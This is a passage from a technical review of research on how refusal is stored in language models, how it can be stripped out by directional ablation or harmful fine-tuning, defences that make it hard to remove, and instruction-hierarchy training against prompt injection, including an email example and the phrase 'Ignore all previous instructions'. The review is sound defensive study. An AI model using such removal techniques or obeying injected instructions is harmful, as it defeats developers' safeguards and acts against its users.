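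1. Subtract the base model's weights from those of the released chat model. The difference is everything that post-training changed.
2. Find the main directions of this difference in each weight matrix, ranked by how much of the change they account for. The standard tool is singular value decomposition.
3. Train the chat model further, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful exchanges, and record how each run changes the weights.
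4. Keep only the part of each later change that lies along the main directions, and add it to the chat model.
5. Repeat the previous step with random directions.

If the columns of U are the chosen directions and Δ is the later change, the part kept is UUᵀΔ. This is the same kind of projection as in directional ablation, but it acts on a change in the weights.

A subspace that only safety used should pass on much of the effect of harmful training but little of the effect of mathematics training. The table shows the results when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. It gives the gain in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, after mathematics training and the rise in harmfulness, scored on a scale of 1 to 5, after harmful training.

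| Model | Accuracy gain: whole change | Main directions | Random directions | Rise in harm: whole change | Main directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 23 | 8 | 4 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 6 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2 7B | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

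In the two smallest models, the main directions passed on about twice as much of the mathematics training as random directions did, and about 2 to 2.5 times as much of the harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are powerful for learning in general and have no special connection to safety.

The three larger models support this less clearly. Their main directions passed on much more harm than random ones but hardly more mathematical ability. Perhaps the directions are more specific to safety in these models. Mathematics training may also have added too little to show a difference, since one point on GSM8K is within the noise. However, Qwen2.5 3B gained three points more from the main directions than from random ones when the researchers kept three quarters of the directions.

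The removal experiment is harder to reconcile with a safety subspace. The researchers trained the chat models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful exchanges, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the main directions. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Removing the main directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness by about the same amount.

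One objection is that post-training teaches much besides safety, so its main directions were never likely to be specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the tests on base models they had tuned only on safe responses. But this tuning didn't make the models very safe. Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the released chat version scores 1.74. They got similar results after training a small Llama model with a different method, based on preferences between responses. Still, the study is better evidence about the main directions of ordinary post-training than about where thorough safety training would change the weights.

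### How both results can hold

A toy model with three weights, (a, b, c), can reproduce both sets of findings. Its skill at mathematics is a + b, and its tendency to refuse is b + c. It refuses harmful requests when this tendency exceeds 3.5. Post-training moves the weights from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 3, 1), so skill and tendency both become 4.

- Setting c to zero lowers the tendency to 3 and leaves skill at 4. The model stops refusing and loses no skill.
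- Further mathematics training adds (1, 1, 0), which raises skill by 2. The part of this change along post-training's direction, (1, 3, 1), raises it by 1.45. A random direction would give 0.67 on average.
- Harmful training adds (0, −1, −1), which lowers the tendency to refuse by 2. The part along post-training's direction lowers it by 1.45. Removing that part from either change leaves an effect of 0.55.
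- Freezing c doesn't protect refusal, because training can lower b instead and raise a to make up for the lost skill.

Someone can therefore delete refusal cleanly even though it has no region of its own. Deletion requires only some weights, such as c, that refusal depends on and mathematics doesn't. Refusal would have its own region only if that region contained every weight it depends on, but it shares b with mathematics. Wei and colleagues searched for weights like c. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the directions in which post-training had moved the weights most, and b dominates those directions in the toy model.

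Skill and refusal can share b without refusal training reducing skill. In the toy model, post-training improved both by raising a weight they share. The projection experiments therefore don't show whether safety training reduces competence.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair, both built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they copied only the MLP weights, which process each token separately. Given 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, the resulting model refused 19, 17 and 27. When they copied only the attention weights, the model refused 5, 2 and 10. The comparison is uneven because these models have far more MLP weights than attention weights.

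Transplanting the MLP weights also caused unwanted refusals. On one benchmark, the model refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts, compared with none after the attention transplant. When Zong and colleagues added MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful first choice in all six searches. But in five of the searches, adding more safety-trained layers sometimes reduced refusals. The effect of a group of weights evidently depends on the weights around it, so a region may not contain a fixed amount of refusal.

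### What "not linearly separable" means

Ponkshe and colleagues go further in their conclusion, writing that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs". Taken literally, this conflicts with the success of directional ablation and with evidence from probes. Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of Llama-2's attention heads, and about half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions more than 95% of the time. (Deleting the heads with the best classifiers was nevertheless a worse way to remove refusal than deleting the selected weights.)

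The conclusion rests partly on a test that couldn't have reliably detected a direction separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues gave models 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, and found the directions that accounted for most of the models' activity on each set. The directions for the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. But a direction can account for very little of the activity and still separate two sets perfectly.

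Suppose harmful prompts produce the activity (10, 1) or (−10, 1), and harmless ones produce (10, −1) or (−10, −1). The first number accounts for 99% of the squared length in both sets, so their main directions are identical, but the second number separates the sets without error. Subtracting one set's average from the other gives (0, 2), which points along the second axis. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by this kind of subtraction, which explains how they could find it even though comparing main directions reveals no difference.

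In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal in a given model. They say they are disputing a stronger claim, that a stable subspace encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting other learning. Their evidence counts against that claim for the subspaces they tested. The freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues also suggests that refusal depends on more than the weights whose deletion stops it. The two studies disagree much less than their titles suggest, and the broader statement about linear separability should be dropped.

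### Protecting refusal during later training

These results make it doubtful that developers can protect refusal by keeping later training away from a fixed set of directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this can fail even if safety depends on a small subspace, because harmless training that starts at right angles to the subspace can still curve into it. Under the conditions of their proof, the distance travelled into the subspace grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Damage therefore grows at least with the fourth power of training time, and at that rate doubling the training multiplies it by about 16. The result covers only early training, and the main proof assumes that the model starts with ideal safety behaviour, which no real model has.

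Some defences do better than Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion might suggest. They found that filtering along alignment directions improves safety only with a proportional loss of utility. *AsFT* (2025) treats the difference between aligned and unaligned weights as a special safety direction, much like the subspaces they criticise. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested another subspace defence against AsFT while training Llama-2 7B on GSM8K. The new defence reduced the average harmful score from AsFT's 14.4% to 3.6% and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.0%. One subspace method can therefore beat another on both safety and accuracy, though this doesn't show that its subspace contains only safety.

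Developers may also be able to change which weights refusal depends on. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually deleted safety-critical neurons from four models during fine-tuning, while training the models to behave safely without them. The resulting models were much harder to make unsafe by deleting neurons, and they largely kept their general capabilities. Refusal therefore seems to be concentrated in a few weights because of current training methods.

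## Whether training can tie refusal to capability

If refusal sits in a few weights only because of how developers train models, different training could make it harder to separate from competence. Some researchers have compared models that learned to refuse in different ways. Others have trained models so that attempts to remove refusal either fail or ruin the model.

### Three ways of learning to refuse

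Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests by three methods, with matched settings:

- Plain fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses.
- Fine-tuning on reasons, in which the examples first explain why a request is safe or harmful.
- Preference optimisation, which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one.

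They describe all three starting models as base models, but Qwen3-8B had a switchable thinking mode, so it had probably already had some post-training. The table shows the percentage of 420 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, to which the model gave a harmful answer. The figure in brackets is the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on reasons | Preference optimisation |
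|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 (6.0) | 34.3 (59.6) | 6.7 (42.8) | 1.2 (34.4) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 (0.4) | 31.0 (36.0) | 7.9 (0.8) | 0.0 (31.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 (17.2) | 7.4 (62.4) | 4.3 (24.0) | 3.8 (32.0) |

Training on reasons did better than plain fine-tuning on both measures in every model. Preference optimisation gave the fewest harmful answers, and its lead was larger on a second set of jailbreaks. Some of that lead may come from the data. Preference optimisation needs pairs of responses, so it used a differently built set of 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 that the other methods shared.

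Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer and compared its length with the typical size of the model's activity there, to see which layers carry refusal. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's relative length peaked around layers 22 to 30 and then declined after plain fine-tuning or preference optimisation. After training on reasons, it rose gradually without a sharp peak. Training a model to explain its decision therefore seems to spread refusal across layers in these two models. Gemma didn't follow the same pattern.

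However, this measure shows only where refusal is readable. The researchers also replaced the activity of single components on a harmful prompt with their activity on a harmless one. In the Llama model trained on reasons, replacing the activity of one MLP near the output moved the model 90% of the way from refusing to complying. The strongest component in the plainly fine-tuned Llama had an effect about a third as large, and it worked against refusal. By this test, training on reasons concentrated refusal, although the first measure showed it becoming more spread out.

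### A three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods gives a model all three desirable properties in what they call a trilemma: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that can increase without reducing capability, and behaviour that a small local edit can correct.

The evidence about capability is thin. It comes from 200 MMLU questions in five subjects, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The Qwen model trained by preference optimisation scored 49.5% in one unsteered run and 57.0% in another. The paper also doesn't report MMLU scores for the starting models, so the experiment can't show how learning to refuse affected their capability. It would otherwise have been a rare test of whether training can make refusal separable from capability.

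They measured how steering the trained models towards refusal affected their MMLU scores. In Gemma, the strongest steering changed the score by at most two points under all three training methods. In Llama, scores fell from around 30% to between 0 and 4%, again under all three methods. Qwen's results depended on which layers they steered. On this test, whether refusal could be separated from competence depended more on the model than on how it had learned to refuse.

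The Llama result doesn't necessarily mean that refusal and knowledge overlap. Guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores zero has stopped choosing answers. It may have been refusing the questions or writing nonsense.

The researchers tried to make a local correction by steering single attention heads in Llama and Gemma, but it didn't work. The Gemma model trained by preference optimisation still refused about as many harmless prompts as before. Steering several whole layers of the same model lowered these false refusals from 32% to 20%, while harmful answers rose only from 3% to 4% and its MMLU score didn't change.

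"Trilemma" is too strong a word, because three methods that each fall short don't show that the properties are incompatible. Some of the drawbacks that Nguyen and colleagues count against the methods, such as the extra time a model takes to write out its reasons, also aren't failures to achieve any of the three properties. But two of the properties do conflict almost by definition, because a small edit can't correct refusal if no small part of the model controls it.

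### Longer refusals

Chat models usually refuse in a short, formulaic way. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this is why a single direction can capture so much of refusal. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with longer responses, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal and an ethical explanation. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful, then removed the refusal direction from both the original and fine-tuned models.

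| Model | Refusals after removal: original | Retrained | Change in MMLU from removal: original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 21% | 93% | −0.7 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15% | 91% | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14% | 97% | −1.3 | −5.2 |

The retraining lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. In two of the three models, attempting to remove refusal afterwards lowered scores by about five points and still left most refusals in place. This is some evidence that the new training tied refusal to competence. After the edit, the retrained Llama also gave incoherent replies to about 11% of the prompts, whereas the original stayed fully coherent.

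The refusal figures may be too high. A judge model scored each reply as safe or unsafe, and the retrained models had learned to begin with a harmless overview. If the edit removed the refusal but left the overview, the reply could still count as safe. The retrained models were also compared with the original chat models, which doesn't separate the effect of longer refusals from that of further safety training. A comparison with models retrained on the same prompts with short refusals would separate the two.

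### Spare routes to refusal

Another approach is to give the model several independent ways to refuse. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that chat models already have more than one refusal direction, yet removing one is often enough to stop refusals. Their training repeats a cycle:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
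2. Ablate that direction and all those found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with those directions missing, while keeping its responses to harmless ones close to the original model's.

After ten rounds of training on Llama-3 8B, removing all ten directions together raised harmful answers only from 0 to 1%. A comparison model was trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round, so it could keep relying on the older ones. Removing all ten from that model raised harmful answers to 97%. The first model's redundancy evidently came from ablating every earlier direction during training.

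Across five models, the method lowered average accuracy on six general benchmarks by only 0.2 to 0.9 points. False refusals increased more, rising in four of the models and by as much as 26 percentage points in Llama-2 7B, though this test had only 50 prompts. By these measures, developers can install hard-to-remove refusal without reducing competence much. The method protects refusal by adding alternatives rather than by making its removal harm competence, so it doesn't tie the two together.

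The source of the remaining refusals is less clear. The last five of the ten directions were almost inactive on all the prompts, so removing them can't have changed much. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a search for linear directions doesn't detect.

If such methods were already common, refusal should be harder to remove from newer open models than from older ones. In November 2026, Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that it was not consistently harder to remove from the newer ones.

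### Models that break when someone retrains them

The most direct way to tie refusal to capability is to make harmful retraining damage the whole model. The idea grew out of *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which proposed making a model harder to adapt to a harmful task than a new model would be to train from scratch. During training, the method simulates an adversary's attempts to adapt the model and adjusts the starting weights so that those attempts work poorly. In a test on a BERT-style model, an early kind of transformer used mainly for classifying text, the trained model largely resisted learning to identify people's gender but could still learn to classify their professions. Despite its name, the method blocked one task without damaging the model's general ability.

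Later versions aim for a real collapse. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, use the gradient, which is the direction in the space of weights along which a model's error rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Write g for the gradient on harmful examples, b for the gradient on ordinary ones, and η for the step size. A small step of harmful training changes the error on ordinary examples by about

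−η(g·b).

If the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples point in similar directions, a training step on harmful examples lowers the error on both. Wang and colleagues train the model until the gradients point in roughly opposite directions, so that the same step raises the error on ordinary examples. For example, if both gradients have length 1, their cosine is −0.8 and the learning rate η is 0.1, one step lowers the error on harmful examples by 0.1 and raises the error on ordinary ones by 0.08. The method also makes harmful examples harder to learn, so harmful training takes more steps and does more damage.

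In Llama-2 7B, the average score on four general tests was 50.8% with this protection and 51.6% without it. Strong harmful training then pushed the protected model's score below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests, while the unprotected model kept most of its ability and became harmful. Milder training usually left the protected model both capable and safe. Wang and colleagues count the protection as broken if harmfulness exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%. By that standard, it failed narrowly in one case, when the harmful examples came from categories that they hadn't used to build the protection. The term that opposes the gradients roughly tripled the training time.

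Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train models to collapse if they later undergo harmful retraining. At each training step, they calculate where one step of harmful training would take the weights, then adjust the model so that, from there, it would tend to output the word "error" whatever the prompt. Averaged over three models and two kinds of attack, the share of harmful responses after harmful retraining was 4.0%, compared with 25.1% for models with ordinary safety training. Protected models learned harmless tasks about as well as the others, with average accuracy unchanged on GSM8K and within a point on two text-classification tasks. The initial safety training was 2.8 times slower. A low harmfulness score doesn't show whether a model has collapsed or kept refusing, so these averages are better evidence that the method protects models than that it ties refusal to capability.

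Both designs account for only a limited amount of harmful training. Wang and colleagues oppose the gradients at the released weights, but those gradients change as the weights move. Yi and colleagues simulate a single step. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested CTRAP and five other defences on four models. Protection weakened with continued harmful training in all 72 runs, although some models also lost capability and one defence stayed effective on one model. They didn't test the opposed-gradient method but argue that it has the same kind of limitation, because nothing maintains the link between harmful training and lost capability after release.

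These designs also address only one way of removing refusal, which is retraining on harmful examples. Even if that retraining makes a model collapse, directional ablation might not, because it doesn't follow the gradient on harmful examples. Ablation could in principle remove the same model's refusals and leave its competence intact.

### What the developer gives up

Because these protections work the same way no matter who is changing the model, they may also make it harder for a developer to fix a model that refuses too much or refuses the wrong things. If the model has spare routes to refusal, the developer would have to find and correct all of them, including any that a search for directions misses. If retraining can make the model collapse, a badly chosen correction could destroy that copy, and Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore.

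A protected model can sometimes be made less cautious without its capability collapsing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their protected model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts with helpful answers. False refusals fell from 16% to 8%, the model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, and its general score rose slightly. But this fine-tuning kept the original boundary between safe and unsafe requests. A developer who wanted to allow a category of request that the protection had treated as harmful would be training the model in the direction that the protection penalises.

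Developers can also keep a copy of the model from before they added the protection, correct that copy, and repeat the protective training. This is expensive, and people who have only the released weights can't do it. It also requires the developer to notice the mistake and be able to replace the copies in use, which matters if the protected disposition makes the model resist correction.

It would therefore make sense to reduce false refusals before making refusal hard to change. Reducing them may not require weaker safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that omitting the explicit statement of refusal from the example answers used in safety training reduced false refusals, without consistently reducing general ability or safety against jailbreaks.

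## Obeying the higher-ranked instruction: training and internal signals

Even without its refusal direction, Llama-2 often obeyed a system prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests. Developers now train for this kind of obedience directly, because an assistant often receives conflicting instructions, some from people it shouldn't obey.

### Who outranks whom

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to read out the latest message, and the message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that treats all text alike may do it. This is a prompt injection, an instruction that someone plants in material the model should only read. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used this example to argue that models need a ranking of sources to determine which instruction to follow when instructions conflict. They ranked the system message,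 which at that time came from the application's developer, above the user's messages, and put the output of tools such as web search last.

OpenAI, where they worked, has since divided the top level in two. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, reserves system messages for OpenAI and gives application developers their own level below. The order is now system, developer, user, tool. A few root rules rank above all four levels, and no message can override them. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one.

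Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples with compatible instructions and examples with conflicting ones. For the compatible examples, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For the conflicting examples, they mostly trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Robustness to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by more than 30% against jailbreaks, which were absent from the training data.

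The control was a version of the same model trained only on data for general capabilities, which the hierarchy model received as well. Wallace and colleagues report comparable scores for the two on general tests such as TriviaQA. The hierarchy model did worse on two tests of harmless prompts, including one made of prompts that look like jailbreaks. (*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2026 extension to five levels, credits this work as the first training-based response to the problem.)

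### The feasible-set rule

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn the ranking into a procedure. Start with every possible response and go through the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. At each step, keep only the responses that also satisfy the new instruction. If that would leave none, skip the instruction. With Cᵢ as the set of responses that satisfy instruction i, and Bᵢ as the set still allowed after it, the rule is

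Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set isn't empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A conflict over format shows how it works:

1. The system message asks for valid JSON, a format for structured data. The allowed set is now every valid JSON response.
2. The developer asks for French. JSON can contain French text, so this instruction counts.
3. The user asks for the capital of England. Some French JSON answers the question, so this counts too.
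4. The user also asks for plain prose without JSON. Nothing in the allowed set is plain prose, so the model should skip this request.

A correct response is a small JSON object containing the word "Londres".

The result depends on treating the user's question and format request as separate instructions. If they were one instruction, no allowed response would satisfy it, so the rule would drop the question along with the format request. Any JSON in French would then be acceptable, whether or not it mentioned London.

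Tool output is a harder case. Suppose the model looks up the answer on a web page that also asks it to include a link to a shop. French JSON can contain a link, so the model would include it if it took the rule literally. The *Model Spec* gives tool output no authority by default, so the model should ignore the request even though it conflicts with no other instruction. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) likewise treats such additions as violations. It seems better to regard tool output as information than as the lowest rank of instruction.

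The rule also doesn't specify what an instruction implies. Wallace and colleagues wanted a car-sales bot to refuse to explain the Navier–Stokes equations, although its instruction, "you are a car salesman bot", doesn't literally forbid it. Applying a hierarchy well therefore requires some competence at interpreting instructions as well as a disposition to obey the right one.

### Training on simple conflicts

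Guo and colleagues tried to train the disposition to obey higher-ranked instructions while demanding as little competence as possible, so their tasks are easy apart from the conflict between instructions. The higher-ranked instruction might be to include the word "kiwi" or to keep a PIN secret, and a short Python program checks whether the response complies. This avoids using a second model as judge, which could make mistakes that the trained model learns to exploit.

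An attacker model without safety guardrails writes the lower-ranked message. It receives feedback on whether the model in training followed the message, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The attacks therefore get harder as the model in training improves.

Because the program checks only the higher-ranked instruction, a model could score well on many tasks by refusing everything. One group of tasks penalises this. For example, if the system message gives a password and states that it isn't confidential, a model that refuses to reveal it fails. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

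After the full training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human attackers succeeded on 11.7% of their tasks, down from 36.2%, even though they made more attempts per task. The table shows the effects on other measures.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
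| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Harmless versions of its own training tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless versions of TensorTrust, a password game | 0.91 | 0.90 |

OpenAI's announcement post, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), puts these figures under the heading "No capability regressions". That is fair for science and mathematics but not for the chat measures, on which Guo and colleagues report slight regressions. The win rate comes from questions representative of real ChatGPT use, so its five-point drop may matter more to users than one point on AIME. The drop could reflect worse answers or only a less appealing style. Style is a plausible part of the explanation because the preference score, which measures style, also fell.

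Guo and colleagues also mixed some capability tasks, such as writing and tool use, into the training to prevent capability losses. If the conflict tasks lowered the model's GPQA score by three points and the capability tasks restored them, the final score would still be 0.83. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can add this disposition with little loss of capability, but not that the disposition is independent of competence. The 2024 study has the same limitation, since its hierarchy model also trained on capability data.

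### Training without the safety net

Testing whether learning the hierarchy itself damages competence requires training on conflicts without extra capability tasks. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, using 9,544 artificial conflicts. One pairs a system instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags with a user request to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model can't do both, and code can generate the right and wrong responses. Chen and colleagues then trained two models to prefer the right ones.

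Conflict resistance is a model's performance on a task with a conflict divided by its performance on the same task without one. A model that scores 90% without a conflict and 60% with one has a resistance of 67%. Average resistance rose by 34.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points in Gemma4-12B. The average score on eight benchmarks without conflicts rose by 1.7 points in Qwen and fell by 1.1 in Gemma.

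This is better evidence of separability than the IH-Challenge result, because the training included nothing to repair lost skills. The average could still hide losses on individual benchmarks, and four of the eight measures are conflict-free versions of hierarchy tests. In a few cases resistance exceeded 100%, meaning a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of overreaction and recommend adding examples without conflicts.

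How much general ability a model loses also depends on how developers train it. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, used reinforcement learning on 7,192 instruction-following tasks, half of which contained conflicting instructions. Qwen3-8B's score on handling such conflicts rose from 46.5% to 63.5%. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 80.9% to 80.6%, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 93.4% to 94.2%.

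They also fine-tuned all of the model's weights to imitate a larger model's answers to the same prompts. This improved obedience to the hierarchy but substantially reduced general reasoning ability. If obeying the higher-ranked instruction inherently reduced competence, the reinforcement learning should have done similar damage. The imitation more likely caused the loss, though the two methods produced different amounts of obedience.

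### Roles or shortcuts

A model can pass these tests without learning the ranking. Attackers' instructions usually appear in the user's message or in tool output, so a model that ignores anything resembling an attack will look as if it respects rank. To distinguish the two, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, moved the attack into the system prompt. They fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built using Wallace and colleagues' method. They then gave it system prompts that told it to decline certain requests, such as for specific investment advice, and added a sentence telling it to ignore those constraints.

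When the sentence was in the user's message, the model should have kept declining, and it did so 99.8% of the time. When the same sentence came at the end of the system message, which had the authority to cancel the constraint, the model still declined 99.2% of the time. Before the training, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model's responses depend less on who was speaking. The training was meant to have the opposite effect, though the test had only 50 prompts and used a replica of the original training.

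Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as material for the system's task or as an instruction. The correct response always treated it as material. The trained model resisted many new attacks, but it still obeyed a user who asked it to check the grammar of "Access Granted" and output the sentence. Grammar checking resembled the system tasks in its training, so the model may have recognised privileged instructions by their subject. The researchers tested this by swapping the contents of the system and user messages, and the model's output stayed largely the same.

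Adding swapped examples to the training fixed much of this problem, but the model then relied on a different shortcut, giving priority to the text nearest the beginning. Putting a few bland sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the important system instruction lowered the model's success rate against one simple attack from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens also weakened the system instruction, as did changing only the position numbers that represent each token's place in the text. The latter result suggests that distance from the start was itself a cause.

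Wang and colleagues partly remedied the problem by leaving a gap in these position numbers between the two roles. If the system message ended at position 100 and the gap was 512, the user's message began at 613. Every token's position then gave some evidence of its source. In Llama, resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 33% to 62%, with little effect on ordinary inputs.

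It is unclear how far newer training avoids such shortcuts. In the IH-Challenge work, robustness improved from 0.84 to 0.95 on system-user conflicts and from 0.83 to 0.95 on developer-user conflicts, but stayed at 0.86 on system-developer conflicts. A model that had learned only to distrust users, rather than to follow the full ranking, would show this pattern. The pattern could also have other causes, such as system-developer conflicts being more ambiguous. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges more generally that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

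Shortcuts make it harder to tell whether obedience can be separated from competence. Training that leaves benchmark scores unchanged has taught the model something without much loss of competence, but the model may have learned a shortcut rather than obedience to rank. Moving the same instruction between roles is an easy way to check.

### Models that can comply but don't

Differences among released models show that the disposition to obey the higher-ranked instruction is only loosely connected to the ability to carry out instructions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as responding in English and responding in Spanish. They gave each instruction on its own, then put one in the system message and the other in the user's message. They also swapped the two instructions, so that a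 model's preference for English wouldn't be mistaken for obedience.

Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when they didn't conflict. When they did, the share of cases in which a model followed the system instruction ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the best model. Inability to write Spanish or JSON therefore explains almost none of the difference between models.

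The user's message comes last, so a model might side with the user because it follows the most recent instruction. To control for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message as a baseline. Moving the first instruction into the system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. If Llama had merely failed to notice the system's authority, the move would have made no difference.

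About a third of Gemma-3-27B's responses mentioned the contradiction, but putting an instruction in the system message raised compliance by only two points. The model can evidently detect a conflict without resolving it by rank. However, its chat template merges the system message into the user's turn, so the input may not have shown which instruction ranked higher.

McCauley and colleagues found a similar spread in 32 configurations of newer models. Overall compliance with the higher-ranked instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On matching tasks without a conflict, the models averaged 96.6% when the higher-ranked instruction came from the system and 98.3% when it came from the user.

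How reliably a model obeys the higher-ranked instruction also depends on which sources conflict. On average, models upheld system instructions against users 84.6% of the time but upheld users' instructions against tool output only 69.6% of the time. The figures for Qwen 3 235B were 60.4% and 5.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, at 93.1% and 100%. The two scores were strongly correlated across models, but a developer who tested only one could still badly misjudge the other.

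### Reading which instruction will win

Llama-3.1-8B almost always follows the user's instruction over the system's, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues could still predict which one it would follow from its internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before it begins its response. Their best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5 even when one outcome is much more common.

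Much of that accuracy doesn't require looking inside the model. The model follows the system more often in some conflicts than in others, and some phrasings, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", make it more likely to follow the user. A classifier given only the type of conflict, how each side phrased its request and which side had which instruction reached 0.80, so the fair comparison is between 0.97 and 0.80. Probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b beat the same kind of classifier by 20 and 16 points.

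Even this comparison may overstate the probe's advantage. The classifier added up separate contributions from each of these facts, so it couldn't capture effects that depend on a combination of them. For example, if a model prefers plain text to JSON no matter who asks for it, which instruction wins depends jointly on the type of conflict and which side asked for JSON. A classifier that allowed for such combinations would probably score above 0.80, narrowing the 17-point gap.

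The probes probably did not find a general signal of authority, either. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of conflict had an average accuracy of 0.50 on other categories, which is no better than guessing. In gpt-oss-20b, the average was 0.56. The models may encode the winner of a conflict about formatting differently from the winner of a conflict about tone.

### Reading is not controlling

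Balp-Straffon and colleagues next tested whether these signals affect the outcome by steering Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and beginning with "Hello" or "Greetings". They excluded broken responses because one steering setting seemed to double compliance even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops. Without steering, the model followed the system instruction in 13.2% of the remaining responses.

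They trained a separate probe for each of the four conflicts and averaged the resulting directions. Adding this average at layer 12 raised compliance to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes, the natural first choice, raised it only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

The way the best-separating direction is calculated could explain its failure. The method takes the difference between the average activity in the two groups, then gives more weight to quantities that vary little within each group. A steady quantity is easy to read, but it needn't influence anything. Suppose the model's activity consists of two numbers that vary independently:

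- x pushes the model towards the system's instruction. It also varies a lot for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 2. Its averages in the two groups differ by 2.
- y has no effect on the response but happens to accompany the outcome. Its standard deviation is only 0.1, and its averages differ by 1.

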